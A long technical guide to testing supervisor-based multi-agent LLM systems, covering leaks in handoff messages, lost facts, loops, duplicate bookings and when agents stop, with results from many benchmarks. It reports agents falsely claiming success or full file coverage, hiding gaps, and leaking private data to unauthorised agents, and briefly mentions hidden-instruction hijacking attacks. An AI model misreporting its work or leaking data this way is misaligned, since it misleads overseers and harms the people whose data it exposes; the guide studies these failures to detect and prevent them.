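The two-agent system leaked less in its replies than the single agent but more overall. In 41.7% of all two-agent runs, the reply was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as the share of violations that an audit of the reply would miss. But only 68.9% of the runs leaked, so such an audit would miss about 61% of those (41.7/68.9).

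Ordinary use was enough to cause the leaks. Half of the scenarios involved no attacker, and agents' messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks. In separate tests of four frameworks without attacks, El Yagoubi and colleagues found message leaks in only 28% to 35% of runs. They attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but messages in that test leaked about as often without attacks, so some other difference between the tests must explain it.

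Most of these leaks broke policy, but no outsider saw the information. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish three levels: an agent shares more than the task requires, the extra information increases what an attacker or careless logging could expose, and an unauthorised party obtains it. The benchmark mainly measures the first. A company that trusts all its agents and secures its logs may accept some of these leaks, but a hospital may not be allowed to.

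The five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all now old, and their leak rates differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had message leaks in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%, so the 68.8% average is a poor guide to any current model. But all five leaked more often in messages than in replies, which is a good reason to inspect the messages whatever the model.

**More specialists mean more possible recipients.** AgentLeak used only two agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram adapted 485 of its scenarios to larger teams and counted how often a protected value reached an added agent that had no permission to see it. With the model Qwen3-32B, this happened in 35% of scenarios for a team of one coordinator and six workers, about the size of the company assistant in the Berlin example, and in 50% for a two-level hierarchy of seven agents. Across four models and all the larger teams, the rate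 ranged from 9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 66% for GPT-5 mini.

### Facts that get lost on the way

When one specialist's result matters to another, the supervisor has to carry it across, and it can get lost at each step. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, measured this loss with tracers, which are unique strings such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5 that agents should pass on unchanged. The benchmark has 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and the running of computer systems. About a quarter of the tasks test tracers, and each of these plants a tracer with one agent and records how far it travels:

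tracer durability = deepest level at which the tracer appears / deepest level in the team

If a chain has levels 0 to 3 and the tracer last appears at level 1, the score is 1/3. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B scored 94.0% on average, GPT-4.1 mini 80.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 62.6%.

The score can miss losses because it records only the deepest level at which the tracer appears. If two branches end at the same level and only one delivers the tracer, the score is still 1. The score also counts a correct paraphrase as a loss, although that matters less for an identifier than for ordinary text.

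Durability depended heavily on the team's structure. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 96% to 100% in teams where the information could travel directly, 78% in branching teams and 50% where several branches merged. At each step, merging teams dropped the tracer 1.6 to 5 times as often as simple chains, depending on the model. Many of the lost tracers had reached the merging agent from just one branch, and the agent left them out of its combined text.

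In one example, a configuration agent specifies a verified software image, but a security agent, working from other information, specifies a different one. The deployment agent produces a complete and valid file that uses the second image. Nothing in the file shows that the verified image was mentioned.

A supervisor acts as a merging agent whenever it reads several results and then writes the next instruction. Suppose travel returns the train fare, and legal returns a rule that the company refunds only second-class tickets. An instruction to payroll that includes the fare but omits the rule would still look complete. Mazumder and colleagues tested fixed teams without a free-ranging supervisor and gave different team structures different tasks, so their exact figures may not carry over. It is still worth testing requests in which one specialist returns a condition that the others don't mention.

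**Private context from an earlier task.** The benchmark also tests leaks between tasks. It gives the team private strings in task A, runs task B in the same session, and calculates

cross-task leakage = private strings from A that appear in B's output / all private strings in A

The averages were low, from 2.6% for GPT-4.1 mini to 4.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the differences between models were not statistically reliable. The count includes only exact strings, so it would miss cases where an agent described an earlier customer's problem in its own words. Even a 1% average would be a serious breach in a system with thousands of customers.

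All four models are small or old, so both sets of scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Agents that serve different owners

When a specialist belongs to another organisation, such as a supplier's sales agent, its instructions pass between organisations that can't see inside each other. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and tools and acted for its own person or company. They sorted the failures into 20 types in four groups: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which are much newer than those in AgentLeak.

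One of the 20 types is disclosing private information in conversation. Agents pasted in raw files when a single derived fact would have been enough, and buyers' agents revealed spending policies to sellers. In a dispute over a service failure, the two sides filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten outcome checks. But a separate judge of the conversation gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 because it had revealed the confidential cause of the failure.

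Another type is scope distortion, in which an instruction drops, narrows or widens a limit such as a price ceiling or a required approval. A test that only looks for leaks and omissions can miss this. For example, if the employee's travel budget is €150 but the supervisor gives the travel specialist a budget of €250, the budget is present but wrong. The answer key should therefore give exact values for limits, and the tester should compare them with the values in the instruction.

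Some of the runs also had a shared goal and a coordinator, so they resemble a supervisor's work. In one, a legal specialist gave the coordinator a record that limited price protection to 12 months and capped the renewal at 7%. The coordinator never passed it to the agent that updated the customer's file, and the final record lacked the required terms. In others, the lead agent asked a specialist to analyse a document that only the lead had. Some specialists replied that they did not have it, but others answered from what the request assumed, without saying that the document was missing.

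Shekkizhar and colleagues set out to show which failures occur and make no claims about how often they do. Withholding information can also be correct in a negotiation, but a company's own specialists have no reason to hide a fact from a colleague who needs it and is allowed to see it.

### What to plant in a test

A tester can provoke most of these faults by adding known material to ordinary requests:

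| What to add | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A unique fake value for each private field | Exact copies that reach the wrong specialist |
| A private fact in plain words, such as the reason for the move | Paraphrased leaks |
| A tip on writing instructions, placed in the supervisor's own prompt | Advice passed on to specialists |
| A fact that every specialist needs | Dropped shared context |
| Two specialists that write similar files | Swapped ownership |
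| A condition that only one specialist returns | Loss when the supervisor combines results |
| A specialist that asks the supervisor to confirm a detail | Leaks in follow-up messages |
| A second employee's request in the same session | Leaks between customers |

The plain-language fact matters because fake numbers alone would miss most leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 82% of the leaks they classified were paraphrases or other indirect statements, which exact matching and number patterns had not caught. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that Gemini 3.7 Flash passed structured items such as phone and account numbers to added agents in under 4% of cases, but passed criminal history in 64%.

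Requests for confirmation are worth testing separately. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's longer conversations, agents disclosed the protected value in 26% of turns that asked them to confirm something, but in at most 3% of turns of any other kind.

The tester can find out which errors matter by running each specialist twice, once with the supervisor's instruction and once with a correct instruction written from the key. If IT orders the right laptop for the right week both times, the supervisor's omission was harmless or IT found the date elsewhere. *PerspectiveGap* leaves out this step. Running the specialists also checks the key, because a specialist that fails with the "correct" instruction may need something the key doesn't list.

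### Three safeguards and their side effects

Telling the supervisor to respect privacy does little to prevent leaks in its messages. In one of El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, such a prompt reduced leaks in the final reply from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final reply cut leaks there to 1% but had no effect on messages, which it did not check. Protecting the handoff instructions requires a control that acts on them directly or keeps the data away from the supervisor.

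| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structured handoff fields | The supervisor fills in a form with fixed fields for each specialist. | A free-text field can still contain anything. |
| Filtering by recipient | Software checks each instruction and removes what that specialist may not see. | It can't remove what it fails to detect. |
| Access limits outside the model | The supervisor never receives the data, or software blocks it from leaving. | Limits that are too tight withhold needed facts. |

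Of the three, only **structured fields** also prevent omissions directly. If the IT form requires a moving date, the software can reject an instruction without one before IT starts. If the form has no field for a tax number, the supervisor has no obvious place to put it. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend structured fields for what an agent may disclose and where its information came from, but didn't test them. The form also can't check whether a value is correct, so it would accept an incorrect budget of €250.

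**Filtering by recipient** has more evidence behind it. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that detects protected values, looks up whether this recipient may see each one, and disguises, rewrites or removes those the recipient may not see. They compared it with no filter, a general tool for detecting personal data, and blanket redaction, which removes every detected value regardless of recipient.

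| | Forbidden values still readable | Permitted values that got through |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| General personal-data tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Filter by recipient | 29.3% | 94.1% |

The filter stopped almost as many forbidden values as blanket redaction and let through far more of the permitted ones. The result for permitted values is less certain because it is based on only 303 values from 10 scenarios, compared with 34,581 forbidden values. The 0.0% for no filter is also puzzling, because without a filter nearly all permitted values should get through. Either the measure doesn't quite match its stated definition or the figure is an error.

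The filter had failed to detect 95.5% of the forbidden values that remained readable. It most often missed facts stated in ordinary language, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, and 56% of those forbidden values stayed readable. Before tuning, the detector found only 39% of identifiers and similar values in tool inputs, compared with 85% in messages between agents. A developer who adopts structured fields should therefore have the software check permissions by field name and keep the detector for free text.

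**Access limits outside the model** can protect data even when a leak goes undetected. The profile the supervisor sees can leave out the tax number. The supervisor can send payroll an employee ID, and payroll can look up the number in its own records. IT can't open those records, so an ID leaked to IT reveals little.

This only works for data that the supervisor does not need for its own decisions. It also can't stop an agent from repeating data it is allowed to have. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave every agent a separate container with no shared files, but agents still pasted private material into their messages. Other systems label data and block any flow that breaks the rules. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that one of these, FIDES, blocked every violation on a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent.

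**Too much filtering replaces leaks with omissions.** Suppose the supervisor makes all nine deliveries in the Berlin key but also leaks the tax number to IT. Redacting tax numbers everywhere cuts the leak count to 0, but payroll no longer gets the number it needs to change the tax details, so coverage falls to 8/9. If the filter also treats dates and places as personal data, the leak count is still 0, but only two of the nine deliveries remain, the laptop specification and the rail preference.

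Real tests show the same tradeoff. El Yagoubi and colleagues added a filter to messages and shared memory that masked fields outside the permitted set. Leaks through these channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4% of 120 scenarios, but task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where agents legitimately needed to share data. In 50 other scenarios, they prohibited agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task success was only 35% to 65%.

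A filter can also block too much when it tries to prevent later leaks. Ogundoyin and Ikram tried a version that withheld a value from a permitted agent if that agent could forward it to one without permission. It would have blocked 14 of 17 legitimate deliveries, and they left it out of the final system. In a supervisor system, where any specialist's reply can influence the next instruction, such a rule could block almost everything.

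A tester should therefore measure a filter on required deliveries as well as forbidden ones, with enough of each to give a reliable figure. The trace should also record what the filter removed. Without that record, when an instruction reaches payroll with no tax number, it looks as if the supervisor left the number out. If the supervisor isn't told about the removal either, it may respond to payroll's report of a missing number by sending the same instruction again, and the filter will remove the number again.

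## Detecting repeated calls and loops

The privacy filter in the last example can trap the supervisor in a loop. Each call looks like a sensible response to payroll's report of a missing number, but retrying won't work until someone changes the instruction or the filter. To detect such loops, a tester first has to distinguish them from useful repetition.

### Five kinds of repetition

| Pattern | Example from the Berlin request | Should the call run? |
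|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Payroll has confirmed the tax change, and the supervisor sends the same instruction again. | No |
| Reworded duplicate | "Update the tax details from 1 March" becomes "Make sure payroll has the new tax details for March." | No |
| Justified retry | The booking system times out, and the supervisor asks travel to try again. | Yes, a limited number of times |
| Status check | The laptop order is awaiting approval, and the supervisor asks IT whether it has gone through. | Yes, at sensible intervals |
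| Cycle among agents | Payroll wants the fare before it approves the trip, and travel wants the approval before it quotes a fare. | No |

In a cycle, no call matches the one just before it, so a detector has to look further back.

Loops are common in the systems researchers have measured. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a supervisor with a search agent and an execution agent on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and other tools. Loop warnings appeared in 56 runs (34%), even though the supervisor could take only eight steps. In one run, it requested the same search for an Audre Lorde poem twice, then opened two web pages a total of five times.

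Of the 67 runs that produced no usable answer, 56 had triggered some kind of warning, and those 56 used an average of 58% of their tokens after the first warning. Stopping at the first warning could have saved at most that share, because it would also have stopped runs that would have recovered.

Figures for single agents are also high, but they measure different things. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 83% of 221 GAIA runs, the agent made at least one call it could have dropped or merged with another. Most of these calls were aimless searches or needless checks. Repeated calls were less common but more closely associated with wrong answers, especially at the end of a run, when the agent often repeated calls until it reached the call limit without answering.

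### What repeated calls cost

The supervisor reads its whole context again before each call, including the results of all earlier calls. If the context starts with S tokens and each call adds c, then n calls read

nS + c·n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

With a starting context of S = 10,000 tokens and c = 2,000 tokens added per call, the supervisor reads 52,000 tokens over 4 calls and 252,000 over 12, almost five times as many tokens for three times as many calls. If the second of the 12 calls is a pointless repeat, the supervisor reads 12,000 tokens to make it and 2,000 more before each of the ten later calls, or 32,000 in total. These figures ignore caching, which makes re-reading cheaper, and exclude the tokens that the specialists use.

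A status check can use far more tokens than an ordinary call if it returns too much. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code programming session with four subagents running in the background. The supervisor checked on them twice, and each time the tool returned a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, which then stayed in the supervisor's context. In the 12-call example, a 30,000-token transcript returned by the second call would add 300,000 tokens of reading, more than the rest of the run.

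When Garg asked the supervisor to review the session, it ranked these checks above the four subagents' duplicated work in token use. Garg had no token counts for individual calls and treats the ranking as a hypothesis. Even if the ranking is wrong, the supervisor should not ask for a status it already knows, and a status check should return a short answer such as "running", "done" or "failed".

### Why supervisors repeat calls

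**Lost or compressed history.** Long runs often exceed the context window, so the software replaces older steps with a summary. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on single agents solving coding puzzles through many small tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeated a call and got an identical result in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries.

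To test the cause, the researchers either kept or deleted the record of the latest completed call at 300 points in these runs. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. But a record doesn't prevent all loops. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context. The loop rate also stayed at 50% or more when summaries listed past actions.

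A supervisor may repeat a call when the result doesn't show whether the work was done. For example, "Request received" could mean that payroll has changed the tax details or only that it has read the message. Too much status information can also mislead the supervisor. Cognizant's *Building & Debugging a Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a supervisor that runs a 20-step procedure for an aircraft at its gate. After one step, a tool returned the full status history, and the supervisor misread an old "completed" entry and restarted from step 1 three times.

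**Specialists that return without working.** Mendible-Barreto, Vallabh and colleagues (2026) found that specialists in *DynaMate2*, a system for scientific simulations, often acknowledged a task and immediately handed control back. The supervisor then has an unfinished subtask and no new information, so it may well repeat the call. They added a rule to every specialist's prompt that forbids returning control before calling at least one tool. They say this fixes the most common failure they saw during development, but they give no failure counts. A specialist can still call a tool and return without finishing. The rule also prevents a specialist from immediately refusing a task sent to it by mistake, such as a laptop order sent to a payroll specialist. A safer rule would also let a specialist return without calling a tool if it says it cannot do the task and gives a reason.

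Cognizant's supervisor also sometimes restarted tasks when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, treating the original request as new after 15 or more steps. The specialists' replies were much longer than with the previous model, which raised token use per step three- to fivefold and pushed the record of earlier steps out of the supervisor's effective context. In response, Cognizant had the supervisor check for a stored result before each step and skip any step that already had one.

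### A detection procedure

Chen and colleagues count a call in a finished run as a repeat if an earlier call was identical, apart from formatting, and returned an identical result. A detector that runs before the call has no result to compare, so it must check whether anything that could affect the result has changed since the earlier call.

1. **Normalise the call.** Reduce it to the specialist, the action, the values and the relevant state. Write dates in one format and ignore differences in phrasing. The relevant state might include the version of the payroll record, the outcome of the last attempt and any new answer from the employee. It should leave out details such as the current time, or no two calls will ever match.
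2. **Compare it with earlier calls.** Look first for the same specialist, action and values. If there is no match, use a language model or a similarity score to look for a reworded duplicate. Then check whether the last four to six calls alternate among the same agents.
3. **Test whether anything new was learned.** Find out whether the earlier call produced a new fact, changed a record or completed a subtask, and whether the relevant state has changed since.
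4. **Choose a response.** Allow the call, return the stored result, require a change of plan, or escalate to a person.

Here is how the procedure would handle some calls in the Berlin case:

| Proposed call | What happened earlier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll: change the tax details | Payroll confirmed the change, and the record is the same. | Return the stored confirmation. |
| Travel: book the train | The booking system timed out. | Allow up to two retries. |
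| IT: check the laptop order | IT answered "awaiting approval" ten seconds ago. | Return that answer until the next check is due. |
| Payroll: change the tax details | Payroll reported a missing tax number, and the filter has removed it again. | Change the plan, for example by sending an employee ID. |
| Travel: quote a fare | Payroll and travel have each asked twice for the other's answer. | Escalate to someone who can approve the trip. |

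Returning a stored result prevents a second execution, but the supervisor may keep proposing the same call. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused exact duplicates and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of tasks with loops among executed calls fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the model still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it took almost as many steps. Testers should therefore count proposed repeats as well as executed ones.

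Chen and colleagues trained the model to propose fewer repeated calls, using each repeated call as a bad example and the model's next non-repeated action as a good one. The share of tasks in which the model proposed a repeated call fell to 13.6%, and the average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7, with similar task success.

A stronger message can also break a loop. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing DNA sequencing data, forces the model to write a summary when it repeats a tool call. This stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and in the other two the model continued until it reached the call limit. A forced summary doesn't show that the work is finished, so the results still need a separate check.

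### False alarms and thresholds

A detector that matches calls more loosely will block more useful work. In the *DeLoop* tests, 78% of the tasks with summaries contained a near-duplicate, such as a call with slightly different inputs. When the agent had its full history, exact loops were more common in tasks it failed, but near-duplicates were more common in tasks it solved, so many of them were probably ordinary exploration.

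Handoff instructions are harder to match because they are free text and the supervisor rarely writes the same sentence twice. "Find trains for 1 March" and "Find trains for 2 March" look almost identical but request different work, while "book a train" and "arrange rail travel" share few words but can mean the same thing. A detector should therefore compare values such as dates strictly and wording loosely. If only the wording suggests a duplicate, a warning is safer than an automatic block.

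Even a tuned detector makes mistakes. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared its detector with human labels on runs by coding agents. For duplicate steps, 86% of the detector's alarms were correct, and it found 85% of the real cases. For repeated chains of tool calls, 79% of alarms were correct, and it found 76% of the real cases. The detector exempts intended repeats, such as running the same tests again after changing the code.

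Li and colleagues advise against stopping a run automatically at a warning. In one of their runs, the execution agent failed three times in a row, but the supervisor still produced an answer well supported by the collected evidence. They also tried responding to warnings by varying the search or asking for more evidence. In a ten-question pilot, failed runs used 30% of their tokens after the first warning, compared with 64% in the main test at the same difficulty level. But only one failed run in the pilot had a warning, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

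The right threshold depends on how much harm a repeated call can do. The coding agent OpenHands reports being stuck after the same action returns the same result four times in a row. That threshold may be acceptable for searches, but if an agent is ordering laptops, the detector has to stop the second order. A tester can choose a threshold by replaying labelled traces and counting the useful calls each setting blocks and the harmful repeats it misses.

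**Hard limits are a last resort.** DynaMate2 stops by default after 25 transfers between agents. Such a limit must cover the whole loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit across 47 of them. A quarter of the loops were retries with no maximum, and about a fifth were conversations among agents with no limit on turns. The paper also points out that a limit on an inner agent doesn't bound the loop around it. If each specialist may take ten turns but the supervisor may call specialists any number of times, the run can still go on forever.

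### SupervisorAgent: a monitor for loops and long results

In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SupervisorAgent, which monitors an existing multi-agent system and steps in when fixed rules detect an error, a possible loop or a very long result. Despite its name, it does not assign work.

On GAIA, the loop rule triggers a review when the last five tool calls are identical, and another rule triggers one every eight steps. A language model then reads the trace and either approves the repetition or suggests a different approach. It can give guidance at most twice per subtask, so that the monitor doesn't get stuck in a loop too. The five-call rule would miss a second laptop order and a cycle between two agents, although the eight-step review might catch the cycle.

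SupervisorAgent reduced token use on GAIA by 29.7% with GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. That figure counts the tokens SupervisorAgent itself used. The success rate stayed at 50.9%, but the average task took 37% longer.

Shortening long results contributed most to the token saving, which fell to 16.0% without it. The published figures imply a saving of about 31% without the guidance on loops and other inefficient behaviour, so the guidance did not reduce token use overall. The success rate without the guidance was 48.5%, a difference of only about four tasks out of 165.

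Lin and colleagues also describe a question that asked, about a dog harness in a photo, which meat was mentioned in a story on the manufacturer's website. Without SupervisorAgent, the system called three search agents in a row, which tried the website, archived pages and social media without finding the story. With SupervisorAgent, the system stopped paging through a blog, searched for the story directly and found the answer, bacon.

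However, the two runs had identified different manufacturers. The failed run was searching for a story by the wrong company, so a better search method alone would not have helped. When several reworded calls return nothing, the supervisor should also check the assumption they share.

### Repeats that book or buy something twice

A loop detector can't prevent every harmful repeat. Suppose the travel system books the train but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The trace shows a timeout, so a retry looks justified, but it would buy a second ticket.

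Cognizant's aircraft supervisor had a related problem. The gate service assigned the best available gate each time the supervisor called it, so the restarts changed the gate from A16 to A36 and then to A2. The final report listed A2 instead of the original A16. Cognizant fixed this by locking the gate after the first assignment.

A request identifier offers more general protection by making a second execution harmless. The software around the supervisor creates one identifier for the train subtask and attaches it to every attempt. The booking system stores the identifier with the ticket. If the same identifier arrives again, the system returns the existing booking instead of buying another ticket.

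For this to work:

- The identifier must stay the same when the supervisor rewords the instruction, so the supervisor should not invent a new one for each call.
- The specialist's tool must pass the identifier to the system that makes the booking. This also protects against repeats by the specialist itself.
- The booking system must handle two simultaneous requests with the same identifier as one.
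- If the identifier is the same but the date has changed, the system should report a conflict instead of returning the old ticket.
- If the employee really wants a second ticket, the software must create a new identifier.

If the booking system doesn't support identifiers, the specialist should look for an existing booking before it retries. This is less safe, because the first request may still be in progress and not yet visible.

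A tester can check the protection by making a simulated travel system book the ticket and then return a timeout. The system should end up with exactly one ticket, no matter how many times the supervisor retries.

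## Testing when the supervisor stops

When a train booking's confirmation gets lost, as in the last example, the supervisor has to decide without seeing the ticket whether the job is finished. It could report failure when the ticket exists, or success when it doesn't. For each run, a tester therefore needs to check separately whether the work is complete and whether the supervisor reports that it is. The tester checks the work by comparing the payroll, IT and travel systems with the finished state in the answer key, and checks the supervisor's report by reading its final reply.

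### Four outcomes and two error rates

Suppose a tester runs the Berlin request 200 times and gets these invented counts:

| | Supervisor reports completion | Supervisor does not report completion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work complete | 102 (correct finish) | 18 (missed report) | 120 |
| Work unfinished | 48 (false report) | 32 (honest failure, or a limit ended the run) | 80 |

- **False-report rate** = false reports / runs with unfinished work = 48/80 = 60%
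- **Missed-report rate** = missed reports / runs with complete work = 18/120 = 15%

Employees would receive 150 replies reporting completion, of which 48 (32%) would be false. That share depends on how often the supervisor completes the task as well as how accurately it reports the outcome. If it completed 180 of the 200 runs and both error rates stayed the same, only 12 of 165 such replies (7%) would be false.

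The two rates do not measure timing. A supervisor that replies "I couldn't get you a train" after finding one train fully booked has stopped too early, though it hasn't misled anyone. One that makes six pointless calls after the last booking and then reports correctly has stopped too late. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines both errors as rules for checking traces. The tester should also record who or what ended the run, when the work was first complete, and how many calls followed. The time of first completion matters because a supervisor might book the train, carry on and then cancel it, and the final state alone would suggest that it never made the booking.

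Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored completion and reporting separately for single agents in simulated houses. The agents do tasks such as turning on a lamp, see only a camera image, and get no signal that an action has worked. Software compares each agent's closing report with the true state of the house. Here are four of the models, each tested on 1,000 episodes:

| Model | Right final state | Right final state and correct report |
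|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao and InternVL did the work about equally well, but InternVL lost more than half of its successes by failing to report them. In 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the right state, it ran out of steps before reporting, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini did this in 4 of 577 such episodes.

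A model can have a small gap between the two scores and still make many false reports. Claude Sonnet 4 lost only 4 points, yet it made a false report in 69.9% of all episodes. It rarely reached the right state, so it had few successes to lose. Across the ten models the paper analyses in detail, 65% to 88% of false success reports came from agents that had made no measurable progress.

Chen and colleagues then told the agents when a path was blocked or an object was out of reach. Gemini's score for reaching the right state and reporting it correctly rose by 13 points, but InternVL's rose by only 1.5. Better information about individual actions does not fix reporting in every model. A supervisor receives messages from its specialists, so these error rates probably don't apply to it, but the scoring method does.

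*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in work with ordinary software. Single agents had to install the code from a published research paper on a new machine. A hidden test then ran a short version of one of that paper's experiments. Five models attempted 51 tasks each, and 74 of the 255 runs passed.

The agents themselves ended 102 of the 181 failed runs, and a time or step limit ended the rest. In their written reports, the agents gave the status as "success" in 60 of those 102 runs and "partial" in 32. Wang and colleagues count both as mismatches with the test, but "partial" was fairly accurate, since only one of the 33 runs that agents ended with that status passed. "Success" was much less informative. The agents ended 59 passing runs themselves, one of them with the status "partial", so at most 58 reports of success were correct, while 60 were false.

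The three strongest models reported success in all 32 failed runs that they ended themselves. The two weakest did so in 28 of 70. A stronger model may therefore stop wrongly less often but be less likely to report the failure when it does.

DeployBench also contains possible cases of late termination, since 15 of its 74 passing runs ended only when they reached a limit. Some of these agents may have finished the installation just before the limit, so among passing runs that had time to report completion, at most 20% (15/74) failed to do so.

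### Why supervisors stop early

Most evidence on the causes comes from single agents. Supervisors can make the same mistakes, and they also depend on what specialists tell them.

**Supervisors accept a specialist's confident summary as proof.** *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on supervisors. It tested 12 models on tasks that required reviewing every file in a collection, such as a security audit of a billing service. A file counted as covered if the agent or a subagent saw a single line unique to it. Even by this standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

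In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent did not say so in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The share of misleading reports on incomplete reviews rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. The rise doesn't prove that delegation makes a model less honest, because delegation also changed which reviews remained incomplete.

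Reviews falsely reported as complete missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while reviews that covered every file missed 32.4%. The error rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues made the file collections demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

**Agents mistake one finished stage for the whole job.** *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in coding agents' reports. The most common type, with 110 claims or about a third of the total, overstated how much of the work was complete. One agent merged code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for was still missing. In the Berlin case, a supervisor might make the same mistake by treating "laptop request submitted"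 as proof that the laptop had been ordered.

**The agents' final check is too weak.** In DeployBench, the three strongest models ran a real check before stopping in each of the 32 failed runs they ended themselves, but they tested the wrong thing or something too easy. One agent was installing AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It tested a single toy component, which worked, and reported success. The paper's experiment then failed because a required software package was missing. The instructions may have contributed, since they called for a simple test, ruled out the full experiments, and did not describe what the hidden test would run.

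More checking doesn't help if the agent keeps applying the wrong standard. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that an agent running on Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in every report it claimed to have verified all the requirements. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, and the official test failed on that same point.

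Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, studied 310 traces from a single agent that diagnosed computer system failures. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across the three models tested. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Kimi-K2 often quit just before solving the problem or continued indefinitely. The article reports rises of 46% in premature termination and 43% in failing to recognise when to stop.

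Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may finish. They found a correlation but did not test this remedy. The article also classifies incorrect verification inconsistently, once as a fatal error and once as a recoverable one.

**They run out of budget.** A limit on steps, time or tokens can end a run at any point. In *VERDICT* (2026), a system that checks computer programs, budgets guarantee that every run ends, but an agent succeeds only if it has also met every obligation it tracks. Software that doesn't separate stopping from succeeding may present a cut-off run as finished. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) avoids this by returning the findings it can support and a list of what is still missing. For the Berlin request, a supervisor that did this would confirm the tax change and the laptop and report that the employee still has no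 train ticket.

### Stopping a run that cannot succeed

Sometimes a supervisor should stop before the work is complete, for example if no trains run on 1 March. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether single agents recognise when a run is going to fail. They recorded runs by five models on a box-moving puzzle, information searches, software repairs and a warehouse simulation. They then replayed each run and asked the same model after every turn whether it could still finish within its budget.

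Ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms per check in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
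| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The models usually recognised failure late. After 60% of the budget had been used, they still judged more than 70% of the doomed runs to be feasible. The savings were close to zero on the searches because those runs were already short. The savings figures also leave out the resources used to ask the model after every turn.

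Suppose a supervisor makes 100 runs of 100,000 tokens each and 60 succeed. If early stopping saves half the tokens in the 40 failed runs but wrongly ends three good ones, total use falls from 10 million tokens to about 8 million, and tokens per success fall from 167,000 to 140,000. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for web searches, but if each run arranges an employee's move, three employees would not get their moves arranged.

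Stopping also doesn't undo what the specialists have already done. If the supervisor abandons the task after IT has ordered the laptop, it has to report the order so that someone can keep or cancel it.

### Evidence-carrying termination, step by step

With no established way to train a supervisor to stop at the right time, developers can use a completion check, which runs outside the supervisor's own judgement and must pass before the run may end. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes a strict version called evidence-carrying termination. It uses three documents:

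- The **contract** lists every required answer, the evidence that can support it and the calculations the agent may use. Someone writes it before the run, and the agent can't change it.
- The **ledger** contains a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt records the tool, the person and dates concerned, whether the call succeeded, and a digital fingerprint of the response.
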